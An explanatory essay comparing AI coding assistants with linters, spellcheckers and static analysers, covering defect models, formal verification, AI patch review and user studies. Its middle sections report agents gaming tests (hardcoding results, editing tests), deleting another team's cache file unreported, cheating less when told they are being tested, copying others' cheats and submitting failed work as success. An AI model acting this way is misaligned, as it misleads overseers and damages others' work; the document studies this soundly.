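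The older tools can also produce a lot of output. A linter's first run on an old project may give thousands of warnings, and a rename can change hundreds of files. But a developer can deal with warnings one at a time, and the edits in a rename are so alike that an odd one stands out. New code has no such pattern, so a mistake in it is less likely to stand out. Omissions, like the missing `__read_mostly` marker in Levin's patch, are also easy to overlook in a long diff.

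### Reading and acting

A linter without its fixer only reads files and prints a list, so at worst the list is wrong. Fixers and refactoring tools change the project's files, but a team that saved the previous version can restore it. A coding agent may also be able to run commands and call services, so it could delete a database. Restoring earlier code wouldn't recover the database, and a pull request review would come too late to prevent the deletion.

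Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI classifier labelled 17.2% of them as involving destructive actions and 6.6% as involving unauthorised access, neither of which is possible for a linter that only reads files. The classifier rated the harm as negligible or minor in nearly four fifths of all incidents and as severe in 3.4%. The reports are unverified, and there is no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often agents cause such incidents.

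This difference depends on what the developer allows the tool to do. An agent in plan mode, or a chatbot with no access to the project, can normally only propose changes, so its mistakes do no damage until someone acts on them.

### A model of escaped defects

An escaped defect is one that passes every check and reaches production. A simple model with invented numbers shows how the differences between the tools combine.

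Suppose a team makes 10 changes a week and 10% of them are defective. If a reviewer reads every change and catches 60% of the defective ones, an average of 0.4 defective changes get through each week, or two every five weeks.

The team now adds a linter that finds 30% of the defects. If everyone ignores its warnings, 0.4 defects a week still escape. If the developers fix what it finds, 0.7 a week are left for the reviewer, who misses 40% of them, so 0.28 escape. But if the reviewer reads less carefully because there are no warnings, and catches only 40% of what is left, then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 escape, slightly more than without the linter.

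Finally, the team replaces the linter with an assistant and makes 30 changes a week. Only 5% of them, or 1.5 a week, are defective. The reviewer has time to read half of the changes and again catches 60% of the defects in those, which is 30% of all defects. The other 70%, or 1.05 a week, escape.

| Situation | Changes a week | Defective changes | Escaped defects | Escaped defects per 100 changes |
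|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Linter, ignored | 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Linter, heeded | 10 | 1 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Linter, heeded, but review catches only 40% | 10 | 1 | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| Assistant, 5% defective, half reviewed | 30 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 3.5 |
| Assistant, 1% defective, half reviewed | 30 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.7 |

With the assistant and a 5% defect rate, more than twice as many defects escape as with review alone. Each change is half as likely to be defective, and the reviewer reads 15 a week instead of 10, but the increase in the number of changes outweighs both. Even if the reviewer read all 30 changes and still caught 60% of the defects, 0.6 defects a week would escape.

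The rate per change still falls, from 4% to 3.5%. Users are affected by the total number of defects, while a manager deciding whether a particular feature is worth its risk would look at the rate. If the team used the assistant to make only its original 10 changes, 0.35 defects would escape, slightly fewer than before.

If a better model makes only 1% of the changes defective, 0.21 defects escape, about half as many as before the team had any tools. Even without any review, the figure would be 0.3. With half the changes reviewed, fewer defects escape than before the team had tools if the defect rate is below about 1.9%. But a higher volume of changes can cancel this improvement. At a 1% defect rate, the number of escaped defects passes the original 0.4 when the team reaches 58 changes a week, which is not many for a team that uses agents.

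So a claim that assistants make software more or less reliable has to account for volume, the quality of the model and the amount of checking. The case for the linter depends much less on these factors. The reviewer's catch rate would have to fall from 60% to below about 43% before the linter did more harm than good. Experiments are needed to measure how much people actually rely on such tools and how many defects reviewers catch.

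The model makes some generous simplifications. It counts a misspelled label and a deleted database as one defect each. It also assumes that the reviewer is equally good at finding the defects the linter finds and the ones it misses. If the linter found only defects that the reviewer would have caught anyway, 0.4 would still escape, compared with 0.1 if it found only defects that the reviewer would have missed. Finally, the model treats defects as accidents unrelated to the checks, which isn't always true with language models.

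### Passing the check without doing the task

Suppose a test runs `countPasses` on the scores 40, 50 and 60 and expects the answer 2. An agent that has to make the test pass could write this:

```js
function countPasses(scores) {
  return 2;
}
```

The test passes, but the function is useless. The agent could also leave the faulty function alone and change the test to expect 1. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

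Training on tasks that a computer scores is a likely cause, because it makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely, including those that didn't do the job. A human programmer under pressure might also write `return 2`. A linter does nothing like this, because it applies its rules the same way whatever the result.

A real example is less obvious than `return 2`. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task from a public coding benchmark that asks for faster software. The model moved an unusual amount of the work outside the function the test measured and tuned the code to the test's own data. A reviewer would have to understand both the code and the test to see the problem.

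Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat. The AI security company ran each model as an agent in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which it cheated. The scenarios belong to 11 environments, and the company repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

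| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

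These rates don't carry over directly to everyday programming. An agent can cheat only where there is a shortcut, and many routine changes have none, so 4.1% doesn't mean that four in every hundred pull requests from Fable 5.2 contain a cheat. The average also weights every scenario equally, regardless of how often developers meet such a situation. Some of the scenarios, like the one with the build cache, aren't mainly about writing code.

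The exact order of the models is also uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so small differences may be due to chance, though the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for that. Other tests can also give quite different numbers. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's tests, but on the unfinished benchmark that peralice used, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

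Models may also behave differently when the prompt shows that they are in a test. In one of peralice's scenarios, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that this was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results come from a few days' work on a single artificial scenario, and peralice calls them very tentative. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a low cheating rate in a test will hold in a real project.

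Even people looking for cheating can miss it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search its own test records for cheating. It treats the cheating rates it finds as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

Whether an agent cheats also depends on its instructions and on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Unlike a faulty linter, which doesn't affect the linters in other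 projects, a cheat left in a shared record can lead other agents to cheat, so a team may have to remove it as well as reject it.

An agent can also fail without cheating and still submit its work as if it had succeeded. Jarmak reports on 1,750 runs in which four models worked on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all of its runs, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. A developer can tell from a submission only that the agent has stopped, whereas a linter that finishes without a warning has at least found no violations of its rules.

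The large differences between models are the most useful part of Gray Swan's results for someone choosing an assistant. A team using GPT-6.2 Astra would have much less reason to worry about this kind of failure than one using Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though both could call their assistant "just a tool".

### Putting the output through fixed checkers

People who defend the comparison can reply that a team can run a linter on the assistant's output, along with its existing analysers and tests, so the assistant itself doesn't have to be like a linter. In the model with invented numbers, a linter that found 30% of the assistant's defects would reduce the defects that escape from 1.05 to about 0.74 a week, if the reviewer stayed as careful as before. A linter also checks just as thoroughly when the team makes three times as many changes.

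The most thorough check of this kind is a formal proof, which, unlike a test, can show that a program has a certain property for every input it covers. A program called a proof checker must accept every step, as with the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Here the tool argument's third step, that reviewers should judge the work and not its origin, holds without the problems it had with Levin's patch.

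Proofs about software used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find any that crash it. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software turned these tests into precise statements of what to prove. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could make the test program crash with a memory error.

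The proofs come to about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but nobody needs to because a proof checker called Rocq has checked them. While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and it prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a security hole in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

This is a strong answer to the worry about hundreds of unread lines, but each proof has a limited scope. It covers a test program, so it leaves out any parts of the library that the test never uses. The code is also compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs. However, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. The proof is about the compiled program, so it holds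 even if the compiler has bugs.

A proof checker doesn't check whether the proved property is the one people wanted. The table shows why by comparing three versions of the exam function: the original with `> 50`, the corrected one with `>= 50`, and one that always returns 0.

| Property, for every list of scores | Original | Corrected | Always returns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function finishes without crashing | True | True | True |
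| The result is between 0 and the number of scores | True | True | True |
| The result is the number of scores above 50 | True | False | False |
| The result is the number of scores of 50 or more | False | True | False |

The original function has the first three properties, and a proof checker would accept a correct proof of any of them. Only the last property matches the exam's rule. The proofs for the 123 libraries concern a property like the first. That property is valuable because attackers often get into systems through memory errors, but a library without memory errors can still give wrong answers.

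Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 translate the code of the Claude Agent SDK, the company's toolkit for building agents, into Lean and got 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes this as an excellent way to find bugs but argues that it doesn't establish that the code is correct. Tolmach and Klaus also argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their company sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in saying so, but a proof does establish only the stated claim under the stated assumptions.

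Checking a property is often much easier than checking code. The last line of the table is shorter than the function, and a teacher who can't program could confirm it. Some software also has a published standard that people can compare the property with. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the standard for its data format. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the standard's English text.

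Most code that companies write for themselves has no such standard. A full description of what it should do can be long, and often part of that description is known only to the people who asked for the software. A team could let an agent write the properties as well as the code and the proofs, but then the same misunderstanding can end up in all three. If the agent took "a score of 50 or more" to mean "above 50", the code would match the property and the proof would be valid, but students with exactly 50 would wrongly fail.

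## How people use spellcheckers, static analysers and AI reviewers

The comparison with AI assistants is reassuring partly because people have used linters and spellcheckers for decades without much trouble. This may be because users check the output well, or because these tools seldom do much damage even when users check poorly. If the second is the main reason, we can infer little about assistants from the older tools' good record, because assistants can do more damage.

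### Spellcheckers and good writers

Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the Katz Business School in Pittsburgh, and his colleagues asked 65 students to edit a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 of them and off for the other 28. The researchers had planted five items of each of these kinds in the letter:

- real errors that Word flagged
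- correct passages that Word flagged as errors (false positives)
- real errors that Word did not flag (false negatives), such as "role-out" for "roll-out"

They also split the students into two groups by their verbal scores on university admission tests. The table shows how each group did with the checker on, compared with similar students who worked without it.

| Item in the letter | Higher verbal scores | Lower verbal scores |
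|---|---|---|
| Errors that Word flagged | Better | Much better, level with the higher group |
| Correct passages that Word flagged | Much worse | Much worse |
| Errors that Word did not flag | Missed about twice as many | Worse |

Word helped students correct the errors it flagged, and the weaker writers gained most. But students in both groups also made correct text wrong by following its suggestions, and a high verbal score did not prevent this. In the researchers' example, Word underlines "regression" in "Multiple regression was run" and suggests "regressions". If the writer accepts, Word underlines "was" and suggests "were". The resulting sentence is grammatical but has a different meaning, because multiple regression is a single statistical method.

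The errors that Word missed are the most relevant to code review. Stronger writers found many more of these errors than weaker writers when working without the checker, but did no better than them when using it. The researchers concluded that good writers relied on the checker too much and stopped looking for errors themselves. If the reviewer in the earlier model of escaped defects became equally careless, more defects would escape with the linter than without it.

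The San Mateo Daily Journal reported earlier results from Galletta's group that show the same pattern in total errors. The 33 undergraduates in those results may also have been part of the larger experiment. Without the software, students with higher verbal scores made 5 errors on average and those with lower scores made 12.3. With it, the averages were 16 and 17.

Despite these totals, a spellchecker could easily do more good than harm in ordinary writing, where many errors are simple typing mistakes that it finds. The letter given to the 65 students had as many false alarms and missed errors as correct warnings, and the students hadn't written it and had no stake in it. The experiment does show how people respond to each kind of mistake by the software, and both groups responded badly to two of the three.

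Professional editors can also miss errors that a spellchecker introduces. In October 2005 the *New York Times* reviewed the first episode of *The Colbert Report* and printed the comedian Stephen Colbert's new word "truthiness" as "trustiness". Oxford University Press (2007) pointed out that "trustiness" was Microsoft Word's first suggested replacement, which is probably how it got into the paper.

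### Corrections without a warning

A writer can refuse a suggestion such as "trustiness", but some software changes what people enter without asking. By default, Excel converts some gene names into dates or numbers, so SEPT2 becomes 2 September. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta used a program to search the Excel gene lists that accompanied papers in leading genomics journals. They found converted names in the lists of about one in five of these papers.

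That is the share of papers with at least one mistake, so the share of wrong gene names was probably far smaller. The lists were also supplementary files, which readers may open less often than the papers. Still, the scientists who published these lists knew what a gene name looks like, and a date in a column of gene names is easy to recognise if you look at it, but apparently nobody noticed the dates among thousands of names.

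Excel's conversions are predictable, unlike the changes a coding assistant makes without mentioning them, so Ziemann and his colleagues could write a program to find the conversions. A team that learns of the problem can do the same or change how it imports the data.

### Warnings that developers ignore

The usual problem with static analysers is that developers ignore them. To find out why, Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). All 20 thought the tools were worth using, but false positives and the way the tools presented warnings were among the things that put them off. According to the project's web page, *Fast Feedback Static Analysis Tools*, each interview took 40 to 60 minutes, and the developers also helped to design a better tool. Twenty interviews can't show how common each complaint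 is, but Google and Facebook met the same complaints on a much larger scale.

Google spent years trying to get its engineers to use FindBugs, an analyser for Java code. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the company began in 2006 by running it every night and listing the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640. Many of the remaining bugs were real but not important enough to fix. Google also tried posting the warnings as comments during code review. It stopped in 2011, partly because false positives had made engineers lose confidence in the tool.

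The company concluded that a warning is useful only if someone acts on it. It calls a warning an *effective false positive* if developers see it and take no positive action. A correct warning that a developer doesn't understand therefore counts as one, while an incorrect warning doesn't if the developer changes the code to make it more readable.

One of Google's checks, which looked for calls that gave a text-formatting function too many values, shows why the company judges warnings this way. The function accepted only the placeholder `%s`, but developers kept using other placeholders that work in similar functions. About once a week, someone reported that the warning was wrong, although it was right every time. The reports stopped after the team changed the message to state that only `%s` works.

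Google sets its limits according to how much a warning disrupts the work:

| Where the warning appears | Effective false positives allowed | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| When the code is compiled | None | Fix the code, because it won't compile otherwise |
| During code review | Less than 10% | Apply the fix, or decide against it |

The table omits compiler warnings that don't stop the build, since developers ignored them. The team responsible for Google's C++ compiler checks fixed every existing case of a problem in the company's code, then made the check an error that stops the build.

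During code review at Google, people can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on a warning. If "Not useful" clicks pass the 10% limit, Google switches the analyser off until its authors improve it. In January 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. That is a good record, but the counts leave out everyone who read a warning and clicked neither. Google says it first chose the 10% figure somewhat arbitrarily, but the limit seems to suit developers, and other companies use similar ones.

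At Facebook, the timing of a static analyser's reports greatly affected how many of them developers fixed. The company first ran its analyser, Infer, on its whole Android codebase every night. The Infer team picked 20 to 30 of the issues and assigned each to the developer they thought best able to fix it. The developers fixed almost none of them, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false. Facebook then had Infer comment on each new change during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of what it reported, although the analysis and its false-positive rate were the same.

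The developers explained that they didn't want to drop their current work to think about an unrelated problem, and that a bug in old code might have nothing to do with their own work. By contrast, an author whose change is in review already has that code in mind and probably caused the problem.

This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the old and new code contained different bugs. Testing and use tend to expose the worst bugs in old code, so those that remain often matter less. Developers surveyed at Google considered 74% of the issues the compiler flagged in new code to be real problems, but only 21% of those in existing code. Ignoring an old warning can therefore be sensible. But the difference between almost zero and 70% is so large that timing must account for much of it.

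### Ignored warnings and trusted silence

Developers who ignore warnings and students who trust Word too much are both avoiding effort. Acting on a warning takes work now, for a bug that may never matter. After several false warnings, developers are tempted to skip the next one, and doing so is often reasonable. Students can carry on without effort when Word shows no warning.

Ignored warnings are also much easier to study than complacency. A company can count the warnings its developers leave unfixed, but it can't easily tell when someone has read a function less carefully because the analyser found nothing. Effective false positives include warnings that people disregard, but not wrong warnings that people follow, damaging work that was correct, as Galletta's students did. So complacency may be more common among developers than these companies' figures suggest.

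The easiest way to cut false positives is to report only the most likely bugs, but then the tool usually misses more real bugs. If developers also learn that its warnings are nearly always right, they have more reason to assume that code without a warning is fine.

The older tools' good record therefore comes from their design rather than from careful users. Google and Facebook designed for users who wouldn't go out of their way to check anything. They put warnings where people were already looking, switched off unreliable checks and made the most important ones impossible to skip. This weakens the tool argument if that argument means only that a person should check an assistant's output. It supports a stricter version, in which a team records how often it has to reject or undo the assistant's work and stops using the assistant for tasks where this happens too often.

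### AI as a reviewer

An AI reviewer comments on a change but doesn't edit the code. This is the closest a language model comes to working as a linter, though it might also find mistakes that no rule covers, like the one in `countPasses`.

Kernel developers' opinions of these reviewers changed quickly. In September 2025, shemminger (2025), in *AI review?*, a comment on LWN, called the results from the few tools he had tried "wildly disappointing". The tools gave a lot of vague advice, such as to add more error checks, without indicating where, and missed common mistakes.

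Three months later, the mood at the Maintainers Summit in Tokyo was very different. According to LWN's *Leading items* (2025), Alexei Starovoitov told the meeting that automated tools at Meta produced good reviews about 60% of the time and reviews with some good points another 20% of the time. Fewer than 20% of the review comments were false positives. Torvalds described one machine review as "stunning" because it had raised all his own objections to a patch and a few more.

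Jens Axboe, who had seen similar results with older patches, gave three people a five-line patch that he knew had a bug, a reversed condition. None of them found it, but the AI did. This is only an anecdote about one patch that Axboe chose, but a patch that short should be the easiest kind to check. If people can miss such a bug in a colleague's code, they can also miss it in an assistant's, so an AI reviewer could be useful for both.

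If Meta's rate of false comments was close to 20%, it was about twice what Google allows during code review. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Google counts all warnings that people don't act on, even correct ones. More noise may also be worth tolerating from a reviewer that finds mistakes no linter can. Starovoitov said that even when AI reviews of patches to BPF, part of the kernel, were wrong, they contained good questions, and developers answered them.

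### Sashiko and the cost of wrong comments

In March 2026, Gushchin announced Sashiko, a public AI system that reviews every patch sent to the main Linux kernel mailing list and several others (*Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, 2026). He and his colleagues at Google had built it mostly with an AI coding assistant, and it used the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro model to review patches.

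Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent kernel bugs. He identified them through the "Fixes:" tag, which developers add to a repair to name the earlier patch that caused the bug. Sashiko found 53% of them. LWN's *The Sashiko patch-review system* quotes Gushchin as saying that human reviewers had missed every one.

That is true, but it follows from how he chose the bugs. If a reviewer had caught one before the patch went in, the kernel would not have needed a later fix. The test leaves out all the bugs that people catch, some of which Sashiko might miss, so it can't show whether Sashiko is better than a person. It also doesn't measure false positives. It does show that an AI reviewer working alongside people could catch about half of the bugs that now get past them, if developers act on its comments and reviewers don't become less careful.

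Two days after the announcement, Stoakes posted patches to tidy up some memory-management code, and the discussion turned into an argument about Sashiko. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory management, proposed requiring authors to respond to the AI's comments, and that Stoakes and others objected.

The two sides disagreed about what the numbers meant. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, gives Morton's figure as a hit rate of about 60% on real bugs. Stoakes pointed out that this was the share of reviews, not of comments. In a hypothetical case, Sashiko writes ten reviews with five comments each. Six of the reviews contain exactly one correct comment, and the other four contain none. The hit rate per review is 60%, but 44 of the 50 comments are wrong. An author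 who had to answer every comment would care much more about the number of wrong comments than about the hit rate per review.

A message in the thread, *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory* (2026), outlines how the new process might work. After posting a patch set, the author would wait 24 hours, read the AI review, perhaps post a new version, wait another 24 hours and repeat. The patches would eventually go in, "hopefully" with some approvals from human reviewers. Because every round would include the AI's review but human approval would not be guaranteed, the AI would be harder to ignore than a colleague. The process partly reflects the kernel's long-standing shortage of reviewers, a problem Torvalds had suggested at the summit that AI might solve.

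One memory-management developer liked Sashiko and checked its website regularly, but thought it was too early to email its reviews to everyone because the false positives would be distracting. In May Ts'o compared it with an older testing robot from Intel, which also sent its reports to the kernel mailing list. The robot's code was secret, but hardly anyone complained about it because its reports were useful and contained few false alarms. He thought kernel developers should treat Sashiko the same way, and the ext4 file system's developers had already decided to.

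Ts'o was replying in a thread that Kozlowski had angrily started the day before with *Stop false review statements* (2026). Sashiko had made a formal statement meant for reviewers who have examined a patch and are willing to vouch for it. Kozlowski objected that it could not make such a statement, writing "You are a bot, a tool." He also complained about its many false positives and misleading comments. Both men treated Sashiko as a tool, which Ts'o took as a reason to accept its reports if they were good enough and Kozlowski took as a reason never to count them as a review.

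A false comment from an AI can also take longer to dismiss than one from a linter. The programme of the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) cites a complaint by the kernel developer Marc Zyngier about agents that get "creative about specifications". Their reports are so close to the truth that a maintainer must spend time disproving them. The programme argues that such a report is worse than a missed bug, and that developers will ignore a tool that produces enough of them. This happened to FindBugs at Google. However, a missed bug can do far more harm than a false report if it exposes users to an attack.

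Sashiko and similar systems get written notes about each part of the kernel, including the assumptions that its code relies on, and the model guesses where the notes lack detail. A better model would guess less, but maintainers can improve the notes themselves. As a remedy, the same proposal would therefore give each set of notes an owner and treat it like code. Google did much the same when it corrected its message about `%s`, though it was explaining the code to people rather than to a model.

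Another problem is what to do with old bugs, which Sashiko may also notice when it reviews a patch. In April a developer working on Sashiko was planning to move these into a database for maintainers, so that people submitting new patches wouldn't have to deal with them. But he worried that many would then stay there forever, and thought they were more likely to be fixed if they were reported alongside new patches. The experience at Google and Facebook suggests he was right to worry. He also wrote that he could easily make Sashiko more cautious or more creative, which is the familiar choice between missing bugs and raising false alarms.

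### What AI reviews do to human reviewers

A correct warning can still lead to a bad fix. In *Neat*, a comment on LWN, calvinowens (2026) describes his first experience with Sashiko, which found an obvious mistake he should have caught himself. It then suggested some solutions that he let confuse him. He often learned something from rejecting false positives, but understood why someone in a hurry would resent having to do so.

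There are also signs that reviewers depend on AI. At the summit, Starovoitov said it had "felt devastating" when problems at GitHub stopped the AI reviews of BPF patches for three days. He said he had waited for the service to come back because it reviewed patches better than he did. If it is better, waiting may have been sensible. But a reviewer who waits for the AI is no longer an independent check on it, and the bugs it misses may then reach users.

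A commenter on LWN (October 2025) expected experienced reviewers to cope well because they could dismiss the AI's mistakes almost immediately, while junior developers would have to work through them all. Galletta's results give reason to doubt that experience is enough. The better writers accepted Word's false alarms as readily as the others and lost their advantage at finding the errors it missed. The commenter's better suggestion was that reviewers look through the patch, at least quickly, before reading the AI's review. This gives them a chance to form their own opinion first, whereas Galletta's students saw Word's underlining as they read.

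## Experiments on people checking AI-written code

The students in Galletta's study relied too much on Word's checker when they edited a letter someone else had written. A developer who accepts code from an assistant depends on the tool even more, because the tool also wrote the code. In most experiments on checking AI-written code, people program with an assistant and researchers count the defects in the result, so the count depends on both the person and the assistant. Only a few experiments give people AI-written material with known mistakes and count how many they notice.

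### An early disagreement about security

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people up to two hours to solve short programming problems. Most were students, and 15% wrote code professionally. Of the 47, 33 could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. The researchers then graded the answers for security.

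| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Put commas in a number (C) | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on the first four tasks. But the groups were small, so each person in the group without the assistant accounts for 7 percentage points of that group's results. When the researchers pooled the tasks and adjusted for training and experience, the assistant's effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time if the assistant had no effect. Some differences within single tasks were significant, but the pooled result is weaker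 than the paper's statement that people with an assistant wrote "significantly less secure code".

In the database task, 36% of people with the assistant wrote code that was open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of people without it. In this attack, someone types a database command into a form and the program runs it. The assistant often built its commands by joining pieces of text, including whatever the user had typed, instead of using the standard method that keeps the user's text separate from the command.

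Some participants checked the assistant's code and still missed that it was insecure. One asked for code to sign a message and got an insecure answer that also lacked a line for loading a library. The participant worked out the missing line from the error message, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the code. The tests showed that the code worked but didn't check whether it was secure.

In all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. Those who trusted the assistant less gave more secure answers. In the folder task, people with secure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 1.5 out of 5 on average, while those with insecure answers rated it at 4.0. Distrust may have made people check more carefully, or people who knew more about security may have been both more suspicious and better at the task.

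In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found little added security risk from code-cushman-001, a weaker version of Codex. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 C functions for a shopping list. Half got suggested completions as they typed. Three researchers then spent 22 hours reading all the code together, looking for security bugs.

The assisted students produced severe bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. The researchers took this limit from medical trials before testing the difference against it, and acknowledged that any such limit is a value judgement. The assisted students also wrote about 13% more lines, so their programs would contain more bugs even if the number of bugs per line were the same.

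Of the bugs in the assisted students' code, 63% were in parts they had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. One student accepted a whole function that converted a list item to text. It passed the basic tests, but it copied the item's name into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the name's length, so a long name would overwrite other data. A line near the top of the same file gave the maximum length.

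Differences between the experiments help reconcile these results. Perry and colleagues' only C task didn't clearly favour people without the assistant either. Students easily make memory mistakes in C without help, so a poor suggestion adds less to the total. The Python and JavaScript tasks depended more on choosing a safe library or method. The model often suggested unsafe ones, and many participants didn't know enough to reject them. Sandoval's students also had much more time, and they received short completions rather than whole answers to copy. The difference in participants probably matters less, since both experiments relied mainly on students.

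### Similar tasks with a newer model

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues ran a larger experiment with Google's Gemini, reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026). They recruited 159 developers through Upwork, a freelancing website, and asked each to write part of a web application that lets users register, log in and manage a list of links. One group of 53 used no AI, another used the free version of Gemini and a third used the paid version. They instructed everyone to pay attention to security.

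The researchers gave each working program one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences weren't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that Gemini helped, but it gives no sign of the harm that Perry and colleagues found.

The results for individual weaknesses are more informative than the averages. SQL injection was possible in 21% of the programs written without AI and about 10% of those written with Gemini, the reverse of the earlier result. Unsafe password storage was also less common with Gemini, at about 19% compared with 40% without AI. But at least 93% of the programs in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. This is probably because Gemini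 usually handled passwords and database commands safely without being asked, while participants seldom added a protection it had left out.

Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. Several said they had tested Gemini's output or corrected it from their own knowledge. One trusted the output because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was unsafe. Previous experience with security made no significant difference, which is surprising if catching the assistant's mistakes depends on specialist knowledge. The researchers saw only the finished code, so they couldn't tell how anyone had checked it. They also had to rely on participants to report which tools they had used, and excluded 30 people who admitted to breaking the rules or not using the assigned version.

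*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment on a more specific failure, the "fake fix", which passes the tests a developer can see but leaves a security hole open. Developers will repair security holes with or without AI, and the researchers will use hidden tests to find fake fixes. In a pilot, eight PhD students produced two fake fixes in 16 repairs made by hand and none in 16 made with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The researchers had expected the opposite, but the pilot is far too small to settle the question. They plan to recruit 60 freelance developers for the main experiment.

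### How often people notice a mistake

These experiments don't show how many of the assistant's mistakes people noticed and corrected before handing in their work. Kaufman and Murali (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at a certain point and stops the program if it isn't. Some researchers have suggested that people could check a few AI-written assertions instead of reading all the AI-written code. The exam's pass rule, for example, is easier to confirm than the code of `countPasses`.

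Kaufman and Murali had 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, check assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion about the function's result. They were to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the assertion was too. Half of the assertions were wrong.

Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They did better than guessing, because they rejected incorrect assertions nearly twice as often as correct ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or not.

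The assertion that fooled the most people concerned a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. With clearer variable names, it reads:

```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in first
                         if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

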